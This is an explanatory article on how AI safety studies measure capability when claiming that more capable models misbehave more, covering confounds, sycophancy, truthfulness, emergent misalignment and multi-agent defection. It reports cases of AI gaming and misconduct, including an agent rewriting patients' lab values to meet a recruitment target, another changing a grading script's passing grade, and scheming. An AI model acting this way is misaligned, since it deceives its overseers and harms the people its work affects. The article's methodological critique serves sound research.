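# How experiments measure capability when they claim that more capable AI behaves worse

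## What "more capable" has to mean in an experiment

Many AI safety studies examine whether AI systems behave worse as they become more capable. Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn to continue text and can also run commands and edit files when connected to the right software. The bad behavior includes lying to a user, cheating on a test, and taking too much of a resource that several agents share. For example, Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) reports that more capable models scheme at higher rates, though with high variance between tasks. Scheming here means covertly pursuing a goal that the model's developers or users would reject.

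When an experiment finds that more capable models misbehave more, "more capable" can mean that a model is larger or that its developer used more computation to train it. It can also mean that an agent plans more moves ahead or writes out more reasoning before it answers. Sometimes it means a higher test score, and sometimes only a newer or more expensive product. People use one word for all these properties because they often increase together. But one can increase without the others, so whether more capable models behave worse may depend on which property the researcher picked.

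### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a system can do when it tries, across many tasks or on one named task. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose, roughly, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed at it "if it 'tried'". They put "tried" in quotation marks to avoid assuming that a language model is an agent with intentions. To test for a capability, a researcher has to choose tasks and define success. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a man who may be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If the researcher tests him only on Yuan dynasty vases, his score is evidence of that ability only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike.

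Psychologists call this construct validity, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for language models. The questions may have appeared in a model's training data, the answer key may contain errors, and small changes in wording can shift the results. For these reasons, Kearns (2026) objects in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* to the habit of reporting a benchmark score as if it were the capability itself.

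Propensity is how often a system behaves in a certain way when it is able to and has the chance. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, show how the two notions differ mathematically. In standard test theory, a system of ability θ succeeds on a question of difficulty b with probability

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and a sets how sharply success rises around the point where ability matches difficulty. The curve only goes up, so more ability never hurts. For a propensity the same authors multiply two such curves, one that rises past a lower limit b₁ and one that falls past an upper limit b₂:

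P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and the constant A sets the curve's peak to 1. The paper's example is a choice between a certain $10, a one-in-two chance of $30, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious chooser takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, and both do worse on average than a chooser in between, who takes the chance of $30. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the one for ability.

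Studies of misbehavior usually report only the share of test runs in which the system misbehaved. As Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out, that share mixes capability with propensity whenever the tests differ in difficulty. For example, suppose a weak model can commit a certain fraud in 20 of 100 test runs and does so in half of those, for a total of 10 frauds. A stronger model can commit it in 80 runs and does so in a quarter of those, for a total of 20. The stronger model's observed rate is twice as high, even though its propensity to commit the fraud when it can is only half that of the weak model.

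A loss of ability can also be mistaken for misalignment. Further training sometimes makes a model worse at recalling correct facts or resisting a misleading user. As *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) explains, the model's measured rate of misalignment can then rise with no change in its underlying disposition. To check for this, *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested its models' general knowledge before and after the training that made them misbehave. Scores stayed within about one point, so lost knowledge does not explain the misbehavior, though the misbehaving models did follow instructions somewhat less well.

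### The causal question

A capability proxy is the quantity a study measures to stand for capability. Computing the correlation between a proxy and misbehavior is easy. It is harder to answer the question behind most of these studies, which is whether a system would misbehave more often if it were made more capable and nothing else about it changed. A correlation could arise in at least three ways, and the answer depends on which of them produced it.

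Capability may give a system the skill to misbehave. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) puts agents in workplace scenarios where the honest result falls short of a target. In one, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and must invite at least 50 eligible people a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. One model wrote a short script that replaced the other 25 patients' laboratory values so they would pass the screening. An agent that cannot work out the screening rule or write the script cannot commit this fraud, even if it is inclined to.

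Capability may also remove the need to misbehave. A programming agent that can fix a bug has little reason to tamper with the tests that check the fix, while one that can't may have no other way to pass. The clinical trial scenario can't show this effect, because even a very capable model can't find 50 eligible patients when there are only 30. Scenarios like this are therefore likely to make capability look more dangerous than hard but solvable tasks would, even with the same models.

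Finally, behavior may change because of differences in training that accompany capability, rather than because of capability itself. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often models avoid continuing misbehavior already under way in the text they are given. Claude 4.5 Haiku avoided it in about 91% of cases and the larger but older Claude 4.5 Sonnet in about 76%. Release date predicted the results better than size did, and the paper suggests Haiku's more recent safety training as the explanation. Safety training is a confound here, meaning something that differs along with the capability proxy and could itself produce the change in behavior. A confound can make the effect of capability look better or worse than it is. If developers improve safety training with each release, newer and stronger models will look better behaved even if capability itself makes behavior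 worse.

Several of these effects can operate at once, so a flat result is hard to interpret. More capable models may be better at cheating but have less need to cheat, and the two effects may have cancelled out.

### Changing one property, or comparing finished models

Researchers can test for causation by running or training the same system several times with one property changed. They can also look for a pattern across models that companies have already finished. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did both to study whether more intelligent systems make more erratic errors. They trained their own networks of increasing size on an artificial task, imitating the steps of a mathematical optimization procedure. They also compared finished Qwen3 models of several sizes, and there they call size an "imperfect proxy for intelligence".

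The networks that the researchers trained themselves better support a causal claim, because the researchers decided what else would change. However, these networks are small and the task is a toy one. The finished models are closer to what people use, but their developer chose the data and training for each one, and these may differ between models.

An experiment that varies only network size measures only the effect of size. To make a claim about capability, the researcher must also check that the larger network does the task better, and should have some reason to think that this improvement changed the behavior. Even then, a result in one setting might not hold in another. Among agents trained from scratch, for example, network size has opposite effects in two games.

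With commercial products, it is also hard to say what the model is. Harding and Sharadin identify it with the mathematical function at the product's core and count everything around that function as background conditions. These include the method of picking each next word, hidden instructions that the company inserts before the user's first message, and filters on inputs and outputs. Someone who compares two products is also comparing these conditions, often without being able to see them.

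### Size, data and training compute

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections of varying strength. Its parameters are its adjustable numbers, mostly the strengths of these connections, and its size is the number of parameters. In the main stage of training, the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes.

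There is a simple estimate of training compute, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, derive as follows. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, so four more. That makes six operations for every parameter and every token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

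For models that use only part of their network for any given token, only the active parameters count. The estimate is rough but usable. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and a much more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6.3 × 10^23 operations. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10^23. The second model is ten times as large but took slightly less compute to train, because it was trained on only 20 tokens per parameter and the first on more than 2,000. If the two behave differently, a researcher who ranks models by size can attribute the difference to a tenfold gap, but one who ranks them by compute has almost no gap to attribute it to.

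Both quantities are reasonable to measure, because models get better at predicting text in a smooth and regular way when parameters, data and compute grow together in the right proportions. The European Union's AI Act relies on this connection when it presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. But Erben and colleagues stress that compute is a poor guide to performance on any single task, and misbehavior often needs a specific skill. Training methods also improve, so a given amount of compute produces more capability each year, and two models trained in different years may have very different abilities despite using the same amount of compute.

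Post-training widens the gap further. This training follows the main text-prediction stage and shapes how a model follows instructions, reasons and refuses. Developers may, for instance, give the model good answers to imitate or reward the answers that people prefer. Post-training can take very little compute. Erben and colleagues guess that the imitation stage for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model took about 1% as much compute as the main stage. They also cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 45% to 68% after extra training worth about 2% of the original compute. But for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the share was around 20%. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use, rather than from size alone.

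Compute and size are awkward measures of capability for studies of behavior, because the stage of training that most directly shapes whether a model refuses, flatters or cheats may add little to its compute and does not change its size. Apollo Research found significantly less scheming in the released version of Claude Opus 4 than in an early version.

No capability proxy rules out all such differences. In the table, a "model family" is a group of models from one developer that share an architecture and much of their training recipe. A "combined capability score" is one number computed from results on several benchmarks.

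| Capability proxy | What it holds fixed | What it lets vary |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, within one model family | Developer, architecture, much of the training recipe | Training compute, and often the amount of data and the post-training |
| Training compute | The total number of operations | How they divide between size and data, the quality of the data, most of the effect of post-training |
| Planning depth (future steps an agent evaluates before acting) | The agent's parameters and its goal, if the researcher changes only the depth | Computation per move, and which consequences can affect the choice |
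| Reasoning time (text a model writes before it answers or acts) | The parameters, if the researcher sets the limit for one model | The amount of reasoning, and the difficulty of the task if the researcher only observes the length |
| Combined capability score | The set of tests | Size, data, post-training, developer, earlier exposure to the questions |
| Newer or larger product | The company, and usually the product name | Possibly everything else |

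The entry on reasoning time reflects a problem in Hägele and colleagues' data. Models reason longer about harder questions, so when they sorted questions by reasoning time, they also sorted them by difficulty. Giving a model more time on the same question is a different experiment because the difficulty stays fixed.

Combined scores may depend on model size more than they appear to. Kearns examined the usual statistical methods for extracting a general ability from many benchmark results and found that the dominant factor they produced was largely a proxy for the number of parameters. An experiment that replaces size with such a score could therefore still be using size as its proxy for capability.

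Comparisons between product generations are the loosest. Li and colleagues compared current models with their predecessors in nine product families and found that misconduct rose in four and fell in five. They decline to draw conclusions about which training changes were responsible.

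## Comparing language models by number of parameters

The number of parameters is the easiest proxy for capability to use, because developers usually publish it when they release a model, often in the model's name. Qwen3-8B, for example, has about 8 billion parameters. Researchers prefer to compare sizes within one model family, because differences in behavior are then less likely to come from architecture, training text or the answers that a company rewards during training.

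Small and large models in the same family differ in more than their number of parameters. If a developer trains every size on the same text, the small models get far more data per parameter. If the developer instead increases the data in proportion to size, the larger models may learn more just because they train on more text.

Some small models also come from distillation, in which a "student" model is trained to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", often a larger model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) showed that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data that appears unrelated to them. In one experiment, a model told to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, the teacher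 was a version of GPT-4.1 that gave harmful answers on many subjects. Its students were trained only on numbers, but they gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the control models.

This hidden transmission worked only when teacher and student started from the same model or closely matched ones. A small student and a large teacher can't start from identical parameters, so hidden transmission is probably weak between models of different sizes in the same family. But a student can still learn flattery or refusals that appear openly in the text it imitates. A study that finds no effect of size in a family with distilled models may therefore only have compared a teacher with students trained to imitate it.

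Post-training may also affect large and small models differently. The same examples might teach a large model a general habit but teach a small model only some phrases. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing base models, which have only been trained to predict text, but the results may not apply to the post-trained models that people use.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was an early and influential example of behavior that worsens with model size. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer et al., 2022) tested models of 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In each question, a user described their background and views, then asked the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language research. Larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer, according to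 the summary in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). This happened even in models with no training on human preferences, though Anthropic, their developer, may already have trained them beyond the base model to imitate a polite and helpful assistant.

A year later, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reported the same trend in Google's PaLM models, which had up to 540 billion parameters. Larger models were more sycophantic on questions without a correct answer. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training on instructions paired with good responses, also increased sycophancy on these questions.

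Studies with other tests have often found the opposite. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), larger models held their position longer and reversed it less often when a user kept disagreeing. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) tested small models that score fantasy characters from images, and found that the larger ones tended to be less sycophantic (the correlation between sycophancy and the logarithm of size was −0.963). *SyPS* (2026) measured how strongly social cues in a prompt affect the answer. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, was the least sensitive on average, but models between 7 and 14 billion parameters differed widely from one another.

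The type of question may explain much of this disagreement. To echo an opinion, a model has to infer the user's preferred answer from a biography, and a very small model may fail at that. Larger models would then look more sycophantic partly because they are better at this inference. When a question has a correct answer, a larger model is more likely to produce it, which could make the model less likely to give way. Sycophancy could therefore rise with size on one test and fall on another, even for the same set of models.

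Post-training also has a large effect, which again depends on the test. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at every major stage of training, using the opinion questions from 2022 and a pushback test, in which a user disputes a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question. The pushback score is how often the model switches to a wrong answer.

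| Model | Parameters | Agrees with the user's opinion, base → finished | Gives up a correct answer, base → finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 71.4% → 91.7% | 65.9% → 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 | 7 billion | 71.6% → 93.5% | 78.4% → 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 | 8 billion | 72.1% → 93.5% | 59.0% → 45.7% |

On the opinion questions, the three base models score within a point of each other, although the largest has more than twice as many parameters as the smallest. Post-training adds 20 points or more to each. SmolLM3 gained all of its increase from training to imitate example answers, while OLMo 3 gained more than half of its increase in a final stage of training on tasks with checkable answers. Three model families over a narrow range of sizes can't refute a trend that runs up to 52 billion parameters, but they do show that post-training can change the score far more than doubling the number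 of parameters does.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also separates two behaviors, using 13 saved versions of models from five lineages. Every base model deferred to a claim planted in the prompt. Base models largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, while every post-trained model did. This conflicts with the pushback results in the table, where base models gave way more often than finished ones. Base models are hard to test in conversation. Some of those that Yang and colleagues tested went on to invent new questions, and the researchers had to filter out these outputs. Scores for base models may therefore depend heavily on the test format and the filtering.

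### Truthfulness in the Pythia models

In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) argues that increasing a language model's size first makes it less truthful, then more truthful. The main evidence comes from eight models in Pythia, a family of open base models. They range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and Amin compared their scores on two benchmarks. HellaSwag, which Amin uses to measure reasoning, tests whether a model can identify the most sensible continuation of a passage. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

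Across the eight models, the correlation between the two scores was −0.989, so truthfulness fell almost in a straight line as reasoning improved. Among large models from other families (Llama, Falcon, and OPT above 7 billion parameters), the correlation was above +0.78. Amin interprets this as a change of regime, similar to a phase transition in physics. To locate the change within a family, Amin computes a "coupling" between each model and the next larger one:

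coupling = change in TruthfulQA score / change in HellaSwag score

The coupling is negative when truthfulness falls as reasoning improves, and Amin estimates that it crosses zero at about 3.5 billion parameters in Pythia.

But the correlations with opposite signs come from different samples of models. The correlation of −0.989 covers all the Pythia models, including those with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, which are well past the supposed turning point. If truthfulness had risen much in those two, the correlation could not be so close to −1. The 95% confidence interval for the turning point runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters. Its upper end is beyond the largest Pythia model, so the data are compatible with no turning point within the family.

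Capability and truthfulness can also correlate positively across several families when truthfulness falls with size in every one of them. Suppose the smaller and larger models in one family score 50 and 60 on HellaSwag and 32 and 30 on TruthfulQA. In a second family, trained on better text, they score 75 and 85 on HellaSwag and 42 and 40 on TruthfulQA. The larger model is less truthful in both families, but the correlation between the two scores across all four models is about +0.84. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

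Amin has two replies. The first is that subtracting each family's average scores raises the positive correlation from 0.71 to 0.82. This is not good evidence, because the choice of models depended on the result. Amin included a model in this group only if its coupling was above 0.1, meaning that its family's truthfulness was rising with reasoning at that size. A group selected this way will almost automatically show a positive correlation within families.

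The other reply is that Simpson's paradox can't explain a pattern found inside a single model. In the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, coupling falls from 0.725 in the internal layers to 0.639 at the output. But both values are positive, and "coupling" here means how similar the network's internal activity is on reasoning and truthfulness prompts, not how two benchmark scores are related across models.

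The best evidence for a change of regime would be a single model family in which truthfulness clearly falls and then rises as size increases. Amin reports turning points ranging from 0.12 billion parameters in OPT to 7 billion in Falcon, and cites earlier work in which scores declined with size and then recovered. But Falcon has only three models, and BLOOM, with a reported turning point at 1.7 billion, still has a correlation of −0.981 over its whole range. OPT is a better candidate, with a correlation of −0.428. In OLMo, HellaSwag rose by 13.9 points from the 1-billion-parameter model to the 7-billion-parameter model, while TruthfulQA stayed at 31.1%. Amin counts this as independent confirmation that OLMo sits exactly at the transition, but we would also expect equal scores if size had no effect on truthfulness in that range.

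Truthfulness does not fall at any tested size in Phi, Gemma or Qwen3. Amin attributes this to carefully selected training data and, in the newest Gemma models, to distillation and a changed architecture. So some families may well have a turning point, but the difference between −0.989 and +0.78 mostly reflects a change of sample.

Even a real decline on TruthfulQA would not mean that models lie more, because the benchmark measures how far models "mimic human falsehoods" (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*). Amin used a multiple-choice version, in which a model succeeds if it gives the one correct option the highest probability. A base model may give a popular myth a high probability because the myth appeared often in its training text. A tiny model may not have learned the myth and may choose almost at random,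 so it could score higher without being more honest.

To test for lying, a researcher has to establish that the model can give the right answer and then check whether it gives a different one. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* comes closer to doing this. Its models agreed with plainly wrong sums when the user endorsed them, even when the models could identify the sums as wrong.

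### Misconduct under performance targets

Li and colleagues used their workplace scenarios to compare a smaller and a larger model from each of two families. Each model went through 40 scenarios twice, once with an instruction to reach the target and once with only pressure to reach it, for a total of 80 runs per model. A panel of language models rated each run from 0 to 5. A run counted as misconduct if its median rating was 3 or higher, the range for intentional violations.

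In OpenAI's gpt-oss family, the model with 120 billion parameters misbehaved more often than the one with 20 billion. Only the larger model misbehaved in 10 of 80 pairs of runs, only the smaller one did in 4, and both had the same outcome in the other 66. In Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family, the smaller model misbehaved more often. Only the 27-billion-parameter model misbehaved in 13 of 80 pairs, only the larger model, Max-Preview, did in 1, and both had the same outcome in the other 66.

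The result for Qwen is statistically much stronger than the worsening in gpt-oss, which could easily be chance. If size made no difference, 14 changed outcomes would split at least as unevenly as gpt-oss's 10 to 4 about 18% of the time, and at least as unevenly as Qwen's 13 to 1 about 0.2% of the time. The true chances are probably somewhat higher, because two runs of the same scenario are not independent.

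The Qwen result is weaker as a comparison of sizes, though. Li and colleagues describe Max-Preview as much larger but give no parameter count, and they only presume that the training method stayed constant within each family. Max-Preview is proprietary, and its developer may have given it different safety training.

Li and colleagues propose one explanation for each direction. A larger model may cheat more because it investigates its surroundings more thoroughly and finds more ways to do so. In one scenario, at least 85% of students had to pass an assessment. The smaller gpt-oss model ran the grading script, got a pass rate of 71% and stopped. The larger one read the script's code, discovered that it could set the passing grade, and tried different grades until every student passed.

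A larger model may instead recognize an ethical problem and act on it. In a hospital scenario, a patient had severe abdominal pain and a fever, and the agent had to spend no more than $500 on tests to earn a "green" score. The smaller Qwen model chose $450 of laboratory tests and left out a CT scan. Max-Preview identified that the patient might need urgent surgery and included the scan despite the resulting "red" score.

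Both explanations are plausible, but each comes from reading the records after the outcome was known, and together they could explain any result. The hospital case may also reflect medical knowledge as much as ethics. The smaller Qwen model had read the scoring script too, so closer investigation can't be the only difference between honest and dishonest runs.

Another of the benchmark's results is evidence against the idea that recognizing misconduct explains why behavior changed in opposite directions with size in the two families. Li and colleagues later asked each model to judge its own misconduct. The larger model in each family identified more of its misconduct as unethical, with the share rising from 61% to 90% in gpt-oss and from 71% to 96% in Qwen. If recognizing a violation were enough to prevent it, the larger gpt-oss model should also have behaved better than the smaller one.

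### Emergent misalignment

Size may also affect how a model responds to fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialized dataset. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. This broad misbehavior after narrow training is called emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models. OpenAI does not publish these models' sizes, so this comparison is between products whose parameter counts are unknown.

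Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, compared 13 models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, had both complete 240 neutral sentences, and scored how well aligned the completions were. The difference between the two scores excludes damage that any fine-tuning on code would cause. This difference correlated with model size at r = 0.67 and was near zero in the smallest models. Among the open models, it was significant in both training runs only for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters.

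This correlation depends on a few very large models. DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version have two of the three largest gaps, and GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate, has the third. The correlation also depends on how parameters are counted. Schreiber and Goldstein counted every parameter, but DeepSeek-V3.1 uses only about 37 billion for each token and Qwen3-235B about 22 billion. By active parameters, both would rank below the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which showed a significant gap in only one of its two runs.

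When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned, including the smallest, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. A small model that seems safe after one kind of fine-tuning may therefore become misaligned after another. The test's questions about harm and safety are closer in subject to medical advice than to insecure code, so some of this misbehavior may be a more direct result of the training.

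The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, is a further confound. Schreiber and Goldstein set it separately for each model. They report that cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of its misalignment and kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. A difference in misalignment between model sizes could therefore come partly from different learning rates.

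The same problem affects *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026), which compares three sizes of GPT-4.1. After training on wrong answers to trivia questions, the full model scored 0.80 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, the mini model 0.60 and the nano model 0.73. After training on insecure code, mini was the most harmful. Harmfulness did not rise steadily with size in either case. The training settings also differed, with a learning-rate multiplier of 2 for the two larger models and 0.1 for nano.

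The smaller models did respond differently to corrective training. When Vaugrante and colleagues retrained the trivia models on correct answers, the full model's score dropped to 0.18, almost its original level, while mini and nano recovered less. Retraining on secure code did not help nano, whose score was 0.21 before and 0.23 after.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets with the same training settings, and found no clear relation between a model's size and how much its misbehavior increased. It scores the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. For example, a model that misbehaves in 20% of cases before fine-tuning and 40% after has risen 20 points out of a possible 80, for a score of 0.25. Ministral-3-14B had the highest average score, 0.565, while the much larger Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.306. Within families, Gemma-3's 4- and 12-billion-parameter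 models scored almost the same (0.217 and 0.220), and Qwen3-8B (0.236) scored slightly higher than Qwen3-32B (0.197).

These results do not rule out an effect in very large models, because the largest of the eight has 70 billion parameters and Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation comes mainly from models above 200 billion. But the results conflict with an earlier experiment that Schreiber and Goldstein cite, which used medical data and the same two Qwen3 sizes. In that experiment, the 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model between 0 and 9% of the time. The direction of the size effect can evidently depend on the training data and the test, even when the models are the same.

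Fine-tuning can also damage a small model's abilities more than a large one's. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 percentage points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, while Gemma-3-12B gained 1.3. The share of coherent answers fell by about 27 points in Qwen3-8B and 13 in Qwen3-32B. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* excludes incoherent answers before it calculates misbehavior, so it evaluates Qwen3-8B on fewer answers, which may be unrepresentative.

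## Network size and other settings in agents trained from scratch

Finished language models differ in many ways besides size, and commercial developers keep their training recipes secret. According to *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), this makes it impossible to isolate the effect of rewarding a model during training, so the paper trains smaller open models. *SimHack* (2026) also changes one training setting at a time, including model size, to compare when language models start to cheat.

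Small agents trained from scratch give a researcher more control. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its network to increase that reward. With a simple game and a tiny network, the researcher can change one setting, retrain the agent and compare the results. These agents have no earlier training text, larger teacher model or safety training that could explain a difference.

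### Two games with opposite results

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) trained pairs of agents to play two games on a grid. In both games, an agent can cooperate, or it can defect by pursuing its own reward in a way that can leave the pair worse off.

In the first game, Gathering, two agents collect apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a set number of steps. The agents can also fire a beam, and an agent that takes two hits leaves the game for a while. Firing itself earns no reward, so its only use is to remove the other agent and collect the apples alone. The researchers measured defection as the number of times an agent fired, divided by the time both agents were in play.

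In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a third player, the prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Defection here means hunting alone, measured as two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture. It is 0 if the wolves always hunt together and 1 if they never do.

Each agent had its own network, which took in an image of the nearby grid and estimated the future reward from each of eight actions. The default network had two layers of 32 units. Each agent learned separately and treated the other as part of the environment, so it did not account for how its own behavior might change what the other learned.

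Leibo and colleagues first changed the games. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a tagged opponent stayed away longer, and wolves hunted together more when the group reward was larger. The researchers then varied three settings of the agents:

| Setting increased | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units in the network | Rose | Fell |
| Weight on future reward | Rose | Rose |
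| Store of past experience used for training | Fell | Fell |

*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) reports that larger networks were more aggressive however scarce the apples were.

The payoffs do not explain why agents with larger networks defected more in one game and less in the other. To estimate the payoffs, Leibo and colleagues matched agents that had learned to cooperate against agents that had learned to defect, and recorded what each earned. In both games, the payoffs often formed a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do.

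### Does capacity favor the harder behavior?

Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that a larger network can learn more complicated behavior, whether cooperative or not. In Gathering, an agent has to aim at a moving opponent to defect successfully, but it can collect apples while almost ignoring the opponent. In Wolfpack, hunting together requires coordination that hunting alone does not. Extra capacity therefore helps agents defect in Gathering and cooperate in Wolfpack.

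If this is right, a small network may be peaceful only because it is incompetent. Although firing the beam takes no skill, the firing rate may reflect skill as well as propensity, because an agent that always misses gains nothing by firing and training will tend to remove the habit. The Wolfpack measure has a related problem, because a wolf that tries to join its partner but arrives too late counts as absent.

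The explanation fits the results, but they cover only two games and two network sizes. Many other differences between the games could explain why the effect changed direction. A proper test would start by separately measuring how hard each behavior is to learn. For example, a researcher could reward agents directly for tagging a scripted opponent, then find the smallest network that learns to do it. The researcher could do the same for collecting apples, hunting alone and hunting together.

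The next step would be to change the difficulty of one behavior while keeping its payoff about the same. A wider beam would make tagging easier, and removing the tagged agent for less time could offset the extra hits. Small networks should then defect almost as often as large ones. In a version of Gathering where collecting apples peacefully takes more skill than tagging, larger networks should become less aggressive. If they were still more aggressive, the explanation would be wrong, at least for that game.

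Testing many sizes would also help. The explanation gives no reason to expect further growth to matter once a network is large enough to learn both behaviors well, so a trend that continued far beyond that point would need another cause.

Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, came close to carrying out the second step of this test. They trained pairs of agents in a stag hunt, where two agents that reach a stag together receive 25 points each, an agent that reaches it alone loses 1, and an agent that takes a plant instead gets 2. They used the same rewards and learning method in eight versions of the game. The versions differed in whether the agents and the stag started in fixed or random places, and whether the stag moved toward the nearest agent or wandered at random.

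In five versions, the agents earned high rewards, which required hunting together at least some of the time. In the other three, the pair rarely earned more than 4 points in total, the amount two plant gatherers would get, although successful hunters would have earned 50. So agents can fail to cooperate even when cooperation would earn them far more points, apparently because they do not learn how.

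Yasir and colleagues describe the versions with more random features as more complex, but the number of random features does not predict the failures well. One version failed when its only random feature was a wandering stag, while two others succeeded with two random features each. All three failures involved a wandering stag, which is presumably harder for two agents to reach at the same time. A wandering stag may also take longer to catch, which would make the hunt less valuable to agents that discount later rewards. The experiment did not vary network size, so it can't show whether a larger network would have prevented the failures.

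Network size can also affect how reliably agents learn. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) compared networks of 64 and 128 units in agents that could punish one another. The confidence intervals for cooperation were much wider with 64 units, so the study used 128. An average over small networks may therefore combine runs that learned a behavior with runs that did not. A researcher testing Leibo and colleagues' explanation should look at the individual runs, because a gradual change in the average could hide an abrupt change in how many runs succeed.

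### Valuing future reward

An agent's discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward of r that arrives t steps from now is worth γ^t × r. Suppose an agent that tags an opponent gives up one apple now and gets two extra apples 20 steps later. Tagging is worthwhile if γ = 0.99, because the two later apples are worth about 1.64 now, but not if γ = 0.9, because they are then worth only about 0.24.

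Leibo and colleagues give this kind of explanation for Gathering, where an attack benefits the attacker only later. The explanation fits their finding that even agents with a high discount factor stayed peaceful when apples were very abundant. Apples then grew back faster than one agent could collect them, so an agent gained nothing by removing its competitor.

The same reasoning does not explain the Wolfpack result well. Agents that valued the future more hunted alone more often, but they should have hunted together more often, because waiting for a partner delays the reward in return for a larger one. Leibo and colleagues offer the delay explanation only for Gathering, and the Wolfpack result remains puzzling.

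In other games, valuing the future makes cooperation easier to sustain. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied a repeated game in which each player can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, where b is larger than c. Suppose both players cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating earns b − c in every round, which is worth (b − c) / (1 − γ) in total. A player who defects earns b once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is worth more when

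(b − c) / (1 − γ) > b, which simplifies to γ > c / b

If the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1, γ has to be above one third. A more forgiving strategy is to cooperate if both players made the same move in the last round and defect if their moves differed. Here a defector gains c at once and loses b − c in the next round, before cooperation resumes, so γ has to be above c / (b − c), or one half in the example. Agents learned this forgiving strategy reliably in simulations. The harsher strategy became unstable when γ was high and the agents rarely tried random moves, so valuing the future more did not help every form of cooperation.

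Geng and colleagues found a similar condition for a shared environment that deteriorates after any defection and recovers only when both players cooperate. If cooperation gives a benefit of b_A in the good state and b_B in the bad one, cooperating in both states is stable when γ > c / (b_A − b_B). The more a defection damages the environment, the less agents have to value the future for cooperation to be stable.

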